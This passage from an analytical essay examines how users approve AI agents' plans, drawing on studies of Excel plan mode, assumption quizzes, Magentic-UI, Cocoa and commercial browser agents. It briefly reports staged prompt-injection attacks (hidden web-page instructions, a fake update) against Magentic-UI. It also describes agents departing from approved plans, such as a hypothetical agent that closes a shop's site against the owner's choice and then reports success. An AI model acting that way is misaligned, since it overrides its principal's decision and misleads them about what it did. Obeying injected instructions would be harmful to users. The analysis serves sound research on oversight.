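Professionals have the same problem. *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026) describes teams that build an agent, observe its behaviour and then revise what they ask for. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) adds that programmers have long discovered needs while writing code, and will have fewer chances to do so as AI writes more of it. It also suggests that AI could help by making it easier to build prototypes that show people what they would get. The budget agent could make one sheet that puts savings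 first and another that puts debt first, and let the household compare them.

The Excel study gives some evidence that early questions can lead people to state requirements sooner. In Act Mode, 35% of new requirements emerged only after participants saw the agent's edits, compared with 10% in plan mode, though the total number of new requirements was almost the same. At least in short tasks, people apparently could have stated many of these late requirements earlier if they had been asked.

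But the participants built budgets without having to follow them. A household may not realise that it dislikes saving first until it pays the third month's interest. Usage data can miss such late discoveries too. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 5% of the interruptions by Claude Code users were to change requirements mid-task, but this figure leaves out people who change their minds after the agent has finished.

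Waiting also has a drawback. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents incomplete tasks and supplied the missing information at different points in the work. For the set of tasks where timing mattered most, the table shows the share that an agent solved at least once in three attempts.

| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
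| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

A missing goal leaves it unclear what the agent should produce, and a missing input leaves it unclear which data to use. Providing the goal lost most of its benefit by the time 30% of the work was done, and nearly all of it by 70%. The figures come from few tasks, so small differences mean little.

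This result favours asking about savings and debt at the start, since the answer affects what the budget is for. But the researchers already had the missing information and only chose when to reveal it. A household that hasn't decided can't answer yet, and will need to see something first, such as a draft budget.

### Running part of a plan

Partial execution lets the user see some results before committing to the whole plan. The household could run the steps that list its income, expenses and debts, see that it has $500 left each month, and decide on the order before the agent builds the rest. The agent would have done little that needs changing, so a late decision would do much less harm than in the experiment by Gulati and colleagues.

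Before the Excel prototype, Feng, August and colleagues (2024) built *Cocoa*, a system in which scientists and an agent alternate between planning and carrying out steps in a shared document. But when Kumar and colleagues surveyed five tools with plan modes in June 2026, including Claude Code and Cursor, none of the tools let users run part of a plan.

Six of the 24 participants used the option to pause. The study doesn't report where they paused or whether they changed their minds afterwards, so we know that some people like to pause, but not whether pausing reveals tradeoffs.

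Pausing partway through a plan works best when the early steps produce something the user can inspect and easily undo. A half-finished spreadsheet is readable, but Kumar and colleagues note that a complex program may not produce anything useful until all its parts are in place. The shop owner could run the first two steps of Plan B, pause before the site closes, and have the agent time a trial copy to improve on the four-hour estimate.

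The owner still has to know where to stop. Pausing after step 3 would leave the shop closed, and the button doesn't show that step 3 is where the plan trades downtime for money. The agent could mark such steps, but it would first have to recognise the tradeoff, which it would also have to do to ask a good question.

### What 24 people can't rule out

Each participant made only one workbook per mode, and only half of the workbooks were budgets or schedules. If the researchers balanced the tasks, the budget comparison rests on about six workbooks per mode, so one or two unusual budgets could shift the medians noticeably. The study therefore can't rule out that plan mode makes workbooks moderately better or worse.

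Rare but serious mistakes are even harder to detect. If planning caused a bad mistake for one user in 20, the chance that none of 24 users would experience it is

0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29,

or 29%. The tasks also gave people little to lose. Nobody had to repay a real debt according to the workbook, and a poor choice of film costs an evening.

The high response rate to questions may not carry over to everyday use. A researcher was watching the participants, and the tutorial had shown them how to answer the agent's questions. People working alone might skip more questions, especially by their tenth session. The tutorial also covered plan mode's interface in more detail than Act Mode's, which Kumar and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced how participants felt about plan mode.

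The comparison also can't separate the effect of the questions from the effects of the plan, the editing pane and the option to run part of the plan. Based on where each requirement came from, the questions plausibly mattered most, but a group that got questions without a plan would test this better. If that group did just as well, the written plan would add little for short tasks like these.

Microsoft has since released plan mode in Excel. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*, Copilot edits the workbook directly by default, so users have to switch to plan mode themselves. Kumar and colleagues warn that people who aren't programmers may not recognise which tasks would benefit from planning. Someone who thinks of a household budget as a simple table has no obvious reason to switch, and may never be asked the question about savings and debt.

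## An experiment that made reviewers question a plan's assumptions

After writing a plan, an agent can also ask the user what the plan takes for granted, or what would happen if a step changed, and wait for an answer before continuing. Ghosh and colleagues tested both kinds of question on 214 people in a study published in January 2026. Those who were asked about the plan's assumptions missed the fewest errors, but the evidence that this works better than asking nothing is weaker than the study's summary suggests.

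### Making people think before they accept

Questions like these are cognitive forcing functions, steps that interrupt people to make them think before they decide. The idea comes from medicine, where many wrong diagnoses result from bias rather than a lack of knowledge. Doctors may have to work through a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out" or explicitly rule out an alternative.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. In one design, participants saw the suggestion only if they asked for it. In another, they had to choose for themselves first, and in a third, they had to wait 30 seconds. All three designs were meant to make people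 think, and taken together they reduced overreliance on the AI compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. They didn't eliminate it, and people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

Forcing functions don't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites a study in which people were better at checking and steering a data analysis when they could edit its goals and assumptions. That task is closer to reviewing a plan than judging a patient's risk is.

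### Five writing tasks and four kinds of review

Ghosh and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific. Each person spent about an hour using an AI system for five writing tasks: a library notice, a report on reviews of a productivity app, a persuasive essay about importing prescription drugs, a summary of council minutes and a summary of a news article. For each task, the participant saw a plan of four to six steps and a finished draft based on it. The researchers had prepared the plans and drafts beforehand with OpenAI's GPT-4o, so everyone judged the same text.

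Three of the plans contained a planted error. The plan for the app report emphasised the positives, although many of the reviews were negative. The plan for the council summary omitted the follow-up actions the task required, and the plan for the news summary included irrelevant themes.

Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then did their group's exercise.

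| Group | Exercise | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | Click "Proceed" | 60 |
| Assumptions | Choose at least one step and select the assumptions behind it | 45 |
| What if | Choose the most critical step and describe what would happen if it failed or changed | 50 |
| Both | Do the assumptions exercise, then the what-if exercise | 59 |

Afterwards, participants rated the plan and draft again and wrote feedback, with the chance of a bonus for good comments. The researchers compared each comment with the planted error and counted accepting a flawed plan or draft as overreliance. This test is more demanding than asking people whether they trust a plan, because a vague feeling of doubt isn't enough to pass it.

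The researchers also interviewed 12 other people, who thought aloud while trying the assumptions exercise, the what-if exercise and the version without questions. These people did the same two tasks each time, so they already knew the plans when they reached the second exercise.

### Fewer missed errors, but compared with what?

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group. The table shows the statistically significant differences in the main analysis. The *p*-value, adjusted for the number of comparisons, is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the exercises had the same effect. The effect sizes, *V* and *r*, are 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when the relationship is as strong as possible.

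| Measure | Difference | Effect size | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Assumptions lower than what if | *V* = 0.19 | 0.008 |
| Correct feedback | Assumptions higher than what if | *V* = 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Revised readiness ratings | Assumptions higher than no questions | *V* = 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Revised readiness ratings | Assumptions higher than what if | *V* = 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Mental demand of the exercise | Assumptions lower than both | *r* = 0.12 | 0.01 |
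| Helpfulness of the exercise | Both higher than assumptions | *r* = 0.17 | 0.0001 |
| Helpfulness of the exercise | Both higher than what if | *r* = 0.10 | 0.01 |

These effects are small. With groups of this size, a *V* of 0.19 means a gap of at most about 19 percentage points in overreliance. More importantly, the assumptions group didn't differ significantly in overreliance from the group that just clicked "Proceed". The what-if group had a higher rate than the group without questions, so part of the 19 points may come from the what-if exercise distracting people, though the difference between those two groups could also be due to chance.

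Combining the exercises didn't reduce overreliance further. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that several prompts in a row may spread people's attention too thinly.

The four groups reported similar overall mental load (*p* = 0.39), so the assumptions exercise didn't detectably increase it, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest increase. The assumptions group changed its readiness ratings more often, but the differences were no longer significant once the researchers accounted for individual participants and tasks. Changing a rating doesn't necessarily improve it, since people can lose confidence in a sound plan.

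The comparison of overreliance treats all 285 judgements (95 people each judging three flawed plans) as independent. But someone who reads carelessly will probably miss errors in all three plans, so the result is less certain than the *p*-value of 0.008 implies.

A further analysis of correct feedback did account for repeated judgements by the same person, but its results seem to contradict the first analysis. The reported accuracy was 33% in the assumptions group, 42% with both exercises, 52% without questions and 58% in the what-if group. The most likely explanation is that the researchers mislabelled the outcome and these are shares of wrong answers. The order of the four groups would then match the first analysis, and so would the results for flawed and sound plans, which are also reversed.

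If so, the assumptions exercise cut wrong answers from 52% to 33%, which would be a considerable benefit. But Ghosh and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.002 for this comparison in one place and 0.33, after a correction for multiple comparisons, in another. Until they explain the discrepancy, the study supports the assumptions exercise over the what-if exercise, but only tentatively over no exercise.

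The group sizes are another reason for caution. The researchers assigned people to the groups in rotation, so the groups should have started out nearly equal, but 60 people finished in the group without questions and only 45 in the assumptions group. If impatient people dropped out, those who stayed may have been more careful to begin with. The burden of the questions can't fully explain the dropouts, though, because 59 people finished in the group that did both exercises.

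Ghosh and colleagues conclude that participants found the what-if exercise more helpful than the assumptions exercise, even though it did less to reduce overreliance. The ratings support this only weakly, because the combined exercise scored highest and the difference between the two single exercises wasn't significant. In the interviews, six people liked the assumptions exercise best and four preferred the what-if exercise. People clearly rated the combined exercise above the assumptions exercise, but they didn't catch more errors with it. A company that chose between those two by asking its users could easily add questions that don't help them catch errors.

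### Forty complaints about colour and two electric shocks

The second step of the plan for the app report was to "identify frequently mentioned issues or praise points across reviews". This wasn't one of the planted errors, and most people would find it sensible. The quiz for this step listed "Frequency of mention indicates relative importance to users" as a possible assumption behind it.

Suppose a company that sells electric kettles asks an agent to summarise 500 customer reviews using the same plan. Forty reviews complain that the kettle's colour doesn't match the photo, and two report an electric shock from the handle. Ranking the complaints by frequency would treat the colour as 20 times as important as the shocks.

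Let *c* be the harm from one wrong colour and *s* the harm from one shock. The colour deserves the higher rank only if

40*c* > 2*s*, which means *s* < 20*c*.

If each wrong colour costs the company $30 for a replacement, the 40 complaints cost $1,200. Ranking them above the two shocks is then right only if each shock costs less than $600, and a single injury could easily cost more. More than two customers may also have been shocked. If the company has sold 10,000 kettles and the reviewers are typical customers, two shocks in 500 reviews suggest about 40 among all buyers.

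The later steps could hide the shocks completely. The agent groups the feedback into broad categories, picks representative quotes and writes a concise narrative. The shocks might end up under "build quality", illustrated by a quote about a loose lid. Ranking by frequency and keeping the report short can leave out rare dangers, even though the plan has no instruction to omit them. The plan can therefore put common annoyances ahead of rare risks of injury without stating that choice.

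Counting works well when the complaints are about equally serious, such as when 40 people dislike one menu and two dislike another. A reviewer who has used the method many times has little reason to question it now. The quiz helps by stating the ranking in words.

But the quiz tests only whether users can identify the AI's assumptions, not whether they agree with them. A participant could correctly select the assumption about frequency without considering whether it suits the task. A better question for the kettle company would be "Should rare but dangerous problems come before common, minor ones?" The agent could ask this before reading any reviews, and the answer would change the report.

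At least one interviewee noticed that a plan put one stakeholder's perspective ahead of another's, although the task description hadn't asked for that. This is only one person's account, but it is the study's most direct evidence that questioning assumptions can reveal a tradeoff.

### Why "what if" might still suit tradeoffs

One might expect the what-if exercise to reveal tradeoffs better, because it asks the reviewer to imagine a different plan. For the shop's database, asking "What if we didn't close the site?" leads the owner directly to copying the records while customers are shopping, and then to the $700 for synchronisation. An assumption such as "the site can be offline for a few hours" can lead the owner to the same alternative, but the owner still has to think of it.

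The exercise in the study was less specific. Participants had to say what would happen if the most critical step "fails or changes". An owner reviewing Plan B could choose the step that copies the records and correctly write "the new database would be empty" without considering downtime. Questions about failure lead people to consider whether the plan will work, and many interviewees described the exercise as double-checking the plan's logic. An owner who thinks of maintenance mode as a routine precaution also probably wouldn't choose it as the most critical step.

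Imagining a different plan takes effort too, because the reviewer has to think of a change and trace its effects through the later steps. One interviewee called the exercise "more mental work than I expected".

The study also measured whether people found errors, not tradeoffs. This what-if exercise was worse than the assumptions exercise for finding planted errors in writing plans, but that doesn't show which exercise would make more shop owners ask about the four-hour closure. Of the three errors, the instruction to emphasise positive reviews is the closest to a tradeoff, since it reassures the product team but tells them less about what is broken. But the researchers scored it as a mistake and didn't compare the exercises by type of error.

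A what-if question would probably work better if it included a specific alternative, as when a doctor has to rule out a particular disease. The agent could ask, "Why not copy the records while the site stays open?" The owner would no longer have to think of Plan A, but this works only if the agent knows about it.

### Hints in the quiz

GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the assumptions quiz, and some of the quiz's answer options nearly gave away the plans' errors. For the council plan, which omitted the follow-up actions, one option was "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness," which would reveal the problem to anyone who remembered the task. Similarly, one option for the app report was that the plan highlighted positives to maintain the team's confidence.

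The what-if questions followed a fixed template and contained no such hints. The assumptions group may have done better because the quiz contained hints about where to look, not because thinking about assumptions is more useful. Adding a group that read the same statements without answering anything would help separate the two explanations.

Hints would be welcome in a real product, but they may be harder to produce there than in the study, where the researchers specified which kind of error the model should put in each flawed plan. An agent that accidentally omits the follow-up actions from a plan may also omit them from the quiz. An agent that treats maintenance mode as routine may write a quiz that never mentions downtime.

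The quiz can also introduce errors. One option for the app report referred to a 300-word limit that the task didn't have. A fixed list of questions about cost, downtime and safety would avoid this and depend less on the agent noticing the tradeoff.

### A finished draft is easier to judge

The participants questioned each plan after the AI had written the draft, which limited how much work the review could save. They could compare a glowing report with the angry reviews it was based on, whereas an owner deciding on Plan B has no result to inspect. Having the draft may have made errors easier to find, although a polished draft can also reassure people.

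The exercises did change how people read. Interviewees who had skipped the plan had to look at it, and many went back to the source material. Doing both before any work begins would probably be useful, but the study didn't test this.

The experiment also didn't include any programming. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that questions about assumptions could help programmers catch misunderstood requirements early, and that what-if questions may be more useful later, when they check for unusual cases and failures. Unlike writers, programmers can also run tests. A test can show that all the customer records arrived in the new database, but not whether the closure was worth $700.

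*I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026) found that software engineers working with coding agents focused on the "happy path", where everything goes as intended, and seldom analysed or evaluated the agent's process and output in depth. Questions about a plan could encourage closer review, but engineers who are reluctant to read an agent's output may be just as reluctant to answer them.

### The fiftieth plan

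Each participant was paid and reviewed only five plans. Someone who uses an agent every day might review 50 within weeks, and attention to permission prompts fell over a similar number of prompts. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) warns that repeated prompts to reflect may lose their effect as people learn to respond without thinking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says a forcing function may improve the average result in an experiment while teaching experienced reviewers to enter meaningless text. Neither paper measured this effect for plans, but the assumptions quiz looks vulnerable because a user can complete it by answering about a single step.

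Reviewers might also learn to ask what a plan assumes on their own, and they would then lose less if they clicked through the quiz without thinking. *Stop Writing for Me* (2026) describes a tool that asked users questions about interpreting a character but left the writing to them. After they stopped using it, participants rated their tendency to recall its questioning style or ask themselves similar questions at 4.87 out of 7. This is only moderately above the midpoint, and people may overestimate their own good habits.

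Whether the quiz is worth the trouble depends on how much of its effect survives. Suppose it takes two minutes and the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, so that 50 quizzes cost $100. One of the 50 plans is Plan B, for a shop that would lose $3,300 by approving it. The quiz pays for itself if it raises the chance of rejecting Plan B by more than

100 / 3,300 ≈ 0.03,

or three percentage points. An improvement of ten points would be worth $330. If habit reduced it to one point, it would be worth only $33, and the user would be better off without the quiz.

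Asking questions about only five of the 50 plans would cut the cost to $10 and give the user fewer chances to get into the habit of clicking through. The agent would have to choose the right five. It could start with plans that take a service offline, spend money or delete data.

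## Magentic-UI and other browser agents: approving a plan before the options are known

A coding agent can read the code before it writes a plan, and the Excel prototype that Kumar and colleagues built reads the workbook. An agent that shops or books travel in a web browser can learn much less in advance. Prices, availability and conditions are on websites it hasn't visited yet, and some appear only after it enters dates or reaches the checkout. Coding agents also run into surprises, such as a failed test, but a browser agent may have to carry out half of its plan to find out what the choices are.

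### A $380 flight and a $410 flight

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to "book the best flight under $400", and the agent proposes this plan:

1. Search for flights on the requested dates.
2. Remove flights that cost $400 or more.
3. Choose the best remaining flight.
4. Enter the traveller's details and book it.

After the traveller approves the plan, the search finds a flight with two stops for $380 and a direct flight for $410. Step 2 removes the direct flight, so the agent books the one with two stops.

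If the journey takes 11 hours with two stops and six hours direct, the direct flight costs $30 more and saves five hours. It is the better choice for anyone who values an hour at more than

30 / 5 = $6.

Most people paying for their own ticket would want to hear about that. But suppose an employer reimburses fares under $400 in full and pays nothing towards more expensive ones. The flight with two stops would then cost the traveller nothing and the direct one $410, or $82 for each hour saved. The limit in the request could be approximate or strict, and the traveller had no reason to say which before seeing the fares.

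In the database example, the agent could have described Plan A but didn't, whereas here it left nothing out. A careful reviewer might have asked what "best" meant, but couldn't have asked whether a direct flight was worth an extra $30, because nobody knew the fares when the traveller approved the plan.

The traveller could give the agent a rule in advance, such as "pay up to $20 extra for each hour saved, even if that goes over $400". Five hours saved would then justify up to $100 more, and the agent would book the direct flight. But this only works for conflicts the traveller foresees, so it doesn't help if the direct flight is non-refundable or lands at an airport 50 miles from the city. Covering every such case would mean ranking price, time, refunds, baggage and airports before knowing whether any of them conflict, and most people would rather see the flights first.

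The search can also hide the tradeoff. If the agent sets the website's price filter to $400, the direct flight never appears, and neither the agent nor the traveller learns that it exists.

### How Magentic-UI asks for approval

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research for studying how people work with agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, writes the plan and assigns each step to a specialised agent, such as the one that operates the browser. If the request is unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question first. It can also search the web while planning, so it might learn roughly what flights cost, but not necessarily which seats are on sale.

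The plan appears in an editor, where the user can change the steps directly, type a request for changes or ask for a new plan. The agent starts only when the user presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept". The plans are short. On three of the four sets of test tasks, the median plan had two steps, and the longest had nine.

The researchers illustrate the benefit with a user who needs a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own website sells the official charger and corrects the plan. Plan review works well here because the user already has the relevant knowledge.

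After the user approves a plan, an "action guard" checks each action before it runs. The developers sorted the actions by whether the user can undo them. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button may or may not be reversible, so a language model decides whether to ask. Users can also have the agent ask before every action, or before it leaves a list of allowed websites.

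The Orchestrator repeatedly checks whether the plan is still working. If it isn't, the Orchestrator writes a new plan and asks the user to approve it. So if every flight cost more than $400, the traveller would probably find out.

The $380 flight causes no such interruption, because the plan succeeds. The Orchestrator could still ask about the direct flight, but its instructions favour finishing the task with the other agents before turning to the user. It is designed to detect when a plan fails, which is easier than detecting that a successful plan led to a poor choice. On WebGames, a set of browser puzzles that each reveal a password when solved, the agent replanned in 52.9% of tasks. Mozannar and colleagues explain that it keeps trying until it has the password, whereas most tasks give no clear sign of success. A flight booking produces a confirmation number whichever flight is booked,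 so the number doesn't show whether the agent chose well.

The traveller can next intervene at payment, when the action guard should prompt for approval. This is a much better time to decide than the start, because the fares are now known. But the prompt accepts only a yes or a no, and it might not mention the direct flight. Four of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI wanted a third option at these prompts, which for the traveller could be "no, book the direct one".

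### Tests with simulated and real users

The researchers tested Magentic-UI in four ways. In the first, they removed the user and turned off all approvals to measure what the agent could do alone. It completed 82.2% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses 15 real websites. Because no user reviewed the agent's plans, this test didn't measure the effects of plan review.

In the second test, a language model played the user while the agent answered 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions may require web research, calculations or reading files.

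| Simulated user | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – |
| A stronger model than the agent's | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| The agent's own model, with notes on each question | 51.9% | 10% |

The notes included a person's plan for solving the question, so the simulated user could compare the agent's plan with one known to work, which a traveller can't do. Besides commenting on the plan, the simulated user helped when the agent got stuck and answered the question itself if the agent gave no answer. With the notes, it supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. If all of those answers were right, they would account for 18 of the 21.6 percentage points gained. Some were presumably wrong, but we still can't tell how much of the improvement came from reviewing plans.

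Mozannar and colleagues consider these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback because real people can step in whenever they like. But real people, unlike a language model, also get bored and skim, so the true value could be lower. Each GAIA question has one correct answer, so the test involved errors but no tradeoffs.

Twelve people each spent an hour in the third test. They ran three tasks at the same time: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, saving tuna recipes to a file, and doing the Seattle Aquarium task that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also describe. Grunde-McLaughlin and Mozannar worked on both papers, which may report on the same 12 people.

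Seven participants often edited the plan before it ran, usually to add personal preferences. Ten changed part of the plan while the agent was working, with mixed success. One complained that the agent seemed to have "a set idea" and wasn't flexible when the participant added an option. Five wanted more clarifying questions when a request was vague, for example about their budget when they asked for restaurant recommendations.

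The participants seemed happy to answer questions about what they wanted, but less happy to confirm harmless steps. Six thought the agent didn't need to ask before adding an item to the shopping cart, and three found it excessive to approve a new plan they had just requested.

The study had no comparison group without plans and didn't count how many poor choices people caught or missed. One participant reported being "generally quite lenient on the plans" because the system was new. The average usability score was a respectable 74.58 out of 100, but only five of the 12 participants said they would like to use the system frequently.

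In the last test, the researchers staged 24 attacks, including a fake browser update and web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None succeeded with the default settings, partly because the agent asked the user before taking a risky action or following a new plan. This is good evidence that the agent stops to ask, but it doesn't show whether people make good decisions when asked.

None of the four tests measures the effect of plan review on its own. The researchers can turn Magentic-UI's plan approval, help during the task and action guard on or off separately, so they could compare results with and without plan approval without building anything new.

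### Cocoa lets the user change the plan between steps

The Cocoa system, which Feng and colleagues built for scientists, offers a way to avoid the traveller's problem. A researcher highlights a question in a project document, and the agent proposes a few plans to choose from. The researcher can edit the chosen plan and assign each step to the agent or to themselves.

The researcher can then run the plan all at once or one step at a time. After a step, they can correct its output, for instance by deleting irrelevant papers from a list, and rewrite later steps. If an edit means later steps no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces them.

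A traveller with a tool like this could run the search, see both fares, and change step 2 to "keep the direct flight even though it costs $410". The traveller would see the actual flights before deciding how strict the $400 limit was. This would work only if the search included fares somewhat above the limit.

Feng and colleagues tested Cocoa with 16 researchers in computer science and related fields. Each researcher used Cocoa for one question from their own projects and an ordinary chat interface to the same agent for another, spending about 25 minutes on each question. The median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 out of 5 with Cocoa and 3 with the chat (*p* = 0.005). The ratings for ease of use and usefulness didn't differ significantly.

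The participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed, added 12 and deleted four. They made some of these changes in response to what the agent had found. After reading the agent's summaries of several papers, one participant added a step asking it to suggest what to pursue next. Two others ran the plan one step at a time to avoid wasting effort on later steps if an early one went wrong.

The participants also spent less of the session just reading results (34%, compared with 54% in the chat). They spent 15% of it correcting results or doing steps themselves. The nearest equivalent in the chat was asking the agent to revise its output, which took up 3% of the session.

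Seven of the 16 then used Cocoa for a week on their own research. They kept more steps for themselves than in the lab, often those involving strategy or original ideas. Their goals also shifted as results came in. One kept the papers from an earlier search, which were clearly relevant, and worked only on the next step to get something different out of them.

This is the best evidence here that people revise plans once they have seen some results, but it doesn't establish that the pauses between steps caused the benefit. The chat interface had no plan, so an editable plan approved all at once might have received the same steering ratings. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that such a version would have been a useful comparison. They also didn't measure whether the research turned out better.

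Mistakes in a search for papers are also unusually easy to correct, because a scientist can repeat the search as often as they like, whereas a traveller can't undo the purchase of a non-refundable ticket. The participants knew their fields well, so they could judge a list of papers more easily than most travellers can judge the conditions of a fare.

### Pausing once, before the first payment

Stopping after every step would take up much of the time the agent is supposed to save. One person in the Magentic-UI study said that "watching what it's doing the whole time" defeats the purpose. For the flight, one pause would be enough, after the agent compares fares and before it pays. Until then the agent has mostly been reading, so the user can change the plan with almost nothing to undo.

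If the purchases depend on one another, the agent should finish all the searches before it asks for approval. Suppose the flight with two stops costs $380 and the direct one costs $410, but the cheaper flight lands after the last train, and a taxi into the city costs $45 more than the train would have. The cheaper flight then effectively costs $425. If the agent asks about the flight today and the taxi tomorrow, both requests look reasonable and neither shows the global tradeoff, so the traveller pays $15 more for a journey that takes five hours longer.

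Some information is unavailable even then. An airline might reveal its baggage fee only after the agent has entered the passenger's name, and the fare might rise while the traveller is deciding. The agent can deal with both by checking the total again just before payment and asking for approval again if it has changed.

### What Google, Anthropic and OpenAI ask users to approve

The three companies' main browser agents handle this differently. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, users of auto browse, a feature of the Gemini assistant in Chrome, review a plan, click "Start Task", and then confirm sensitive steps. When the feature launched in January, 9to5Google (2026) reported that users also had to press the final button themselves when buying or posting something.

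Google advises users to check that Gemini has understood the request, the page and their personal information. A person can check all of these before the search begins. Google describes auto browse as experimental and holds users responsible for what Gemini does during a task.

Anthropic has moved away from plan approval in its Chrome extension. In August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, a user who chose "Manually approve" received a plan listing the websites Claude would visit and the approach it would take. Claude would not depart from the plan without permission. By November, the extension's side panel was running on Cowork, Anthropic's product for general office tasks, and Anthropic says Claude doesn't create a plan for approval there. In manual mode, Claude may ask a question or two and then requests approval for each action.

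Most people no longer start in manual mode, either. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* lists "Automatically approve" as the default in the new panel, which all Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers now have. This setting works much like auto mode in Claude Code. People who prefer to see a plan can switch back to the classic panel.

OpenAI's documentation describes approval of actions but not of plans. The company has withdrawn its earlier browser agent, and its page *ChatGPT agent* directs users to ChatGPT Work, which can operate a browser in the cloud. According to *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT by default asks before it visits a new website, and asks for confirmation before consequential actions such as making a booking or a payment. For desktop apps and the user's own browser, OpenAI describes permissions for individual apps and websites.

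| Product and setting | Plan to approve | What the user approves during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Google auto browse | Yes | Sensitive steps, including the final click on a purchase |
| Claude in Chrome, classic panel, manual | Yes | Websites outside the plan and sensitive actions |
| Claude in Chrome, new panel, manual | No | Each action |
| Claude in Chrome, new panel, automatic (default) | No | Sensitive actions, and some that the safety check blocks |
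| ChatGPT cloud browser | None described | New websites and consequential actions |

Claude is not allowed to make purchases in any of these settings, so the traveller would have to complete the booking. The traveller would at least see the flight before paying for it, though by then Claude may have narrowed the search to that one flight.

Dropping the plan does less harm here than it would in a coding agent. The four-step flight plan contained almost no information about the eventual choice, whereas ChatGPT would ask for confirmation once the fares are known. A confirmation such as "Book the 11-hour flight with two stops for $380?" would give the traveller the facts about one option. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the confirmation also lists the flights ChatGPT rejected. Without them, the traveller is in the same position as the shop owner looking at Plan B.

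A plan is still useful for deciding where the agent should look. Google warns that Gemini chooses which websites to use. If it picks a comparison site that doesn't list the airline with the direct flight, no later confirmation can include that flight. A traveller who knows the airline could add its website while reviewing the plan, just as the laptop owner redirected the agent to Microsoft's store.

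The traveller can also split the request in two with any of these products. The first message might be "find flights up to $450 and show me the best three, with stops and total travel time", and the second "book the direct one" or, with Claude, "open the booking page for the direct one". This takes one more message and a short wait, during which the fare could change.

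## What happens to an approved plan during execution

In the database example, suppose the shop owner approves Plan A, which costs $900 and keeps the site open. The synchronisation then fails. The agent puts the site into maintenance mode, copies the records again, compares the counts and reopens the site four hours later. All the records have arrived, so the agent reports that the move succeeded.

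Each of these actions is a normal part of moving a database. If the owner has already let the agent work on the live system, a check that reviews actions one at a time, such as the one in auto mode, may not block any of them. But the owner agreed to pay $700 extra to avoid a closure, and the shop closed anyway. If an hour offline costs the shop $1,000, the move has cost $900 + $4,000 = $4,900, which is $700 more than Plan B.

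### Repairs, reversals and open choices

When a step fails, the agent can often repair the plan without changing what the owner gives up. It might correct the fault in the synchronisation script and run the script again. The site stays open, and the owner has little reason to get involved.

Closing the site reverses the tradeoff that the owner approved. That isn't always a mistake. At the start, Plan A was the better choice if an hour offline cost more than $175. By the time the synchronisation fails, the company has already spent the $900, so it now has to compare the price of a repair with four hours at *d* dollars each. A repair that costs $1,200 is worthwhile only if

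4*d* > 1,200, which means *d* > 300.

A shop that loses $250 an hour was right to approve Plan A and should now accept the closure, but one that loses $1,000 an hour should pay for the repair. The agent can estimate the $1,200 but doesn't know *d*, so it can't tell which shop it is working for.

Sometimes the plan leaves a choice open. Suppose the new database rejects 200 customer records because their email addresses are malformed. The agent can leave out those records and switch on time, or keep both databases running for another day while someone corrects the addresses. Plan A has no step for this, so neither option departs from it, but the owner hasn't approved either one.

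Repairs that each look minor can also add up to a reversal. Ten repairs at $100 each would more than double the price of Plan A.

Users do complain about agents that depart from an agreed plan. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify 6,623 failures described in Reddit posts about agents, and 763 of them (11.5%) were of this kind. The posts can't show how common the problem is, because people may be more likely to write about unusual or frustrating failures. In a follow-up with 73 experienced users, the failures participants rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. An overnight closure could easily be one of these, since the owner would wake up to a message that the move had succeeded.

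### Why the number of changed steps is a poor guide

The owner could let the agent make small changes alone but require approval for large ones. Planning researchers often measure the size of a change by counting the actions that differ between the old plan and the new one. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) uses this measure in a mathematical theory of what an agent should do when its plan breaks. The agent can repair the plan, write a new one, or abandon the goal, which includes handing the problem to a person.

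A new plan becomes more attractive as a failure affects more steps, counting every step that depends on the failed one. In Plan A, synchronisation is the fourth of six steps and the last two depend on it, so its failure affects half the plan.

Changing a plan also causes trouble for people who relied on it, including anyone who approved it. Tewari puts a price on this, *σ*, for each action that changes. Suppose a repair costs *r*, including any loss of quality, and changes *a* actions, while a new plan costs *p* and changes *b* actions. The agent should repair if

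*r* + *aσ* < *p* + *bσ*.

As language models make new plans almost free to write, Tewari argues, *σ* becomes the only reason to stay with the old one.

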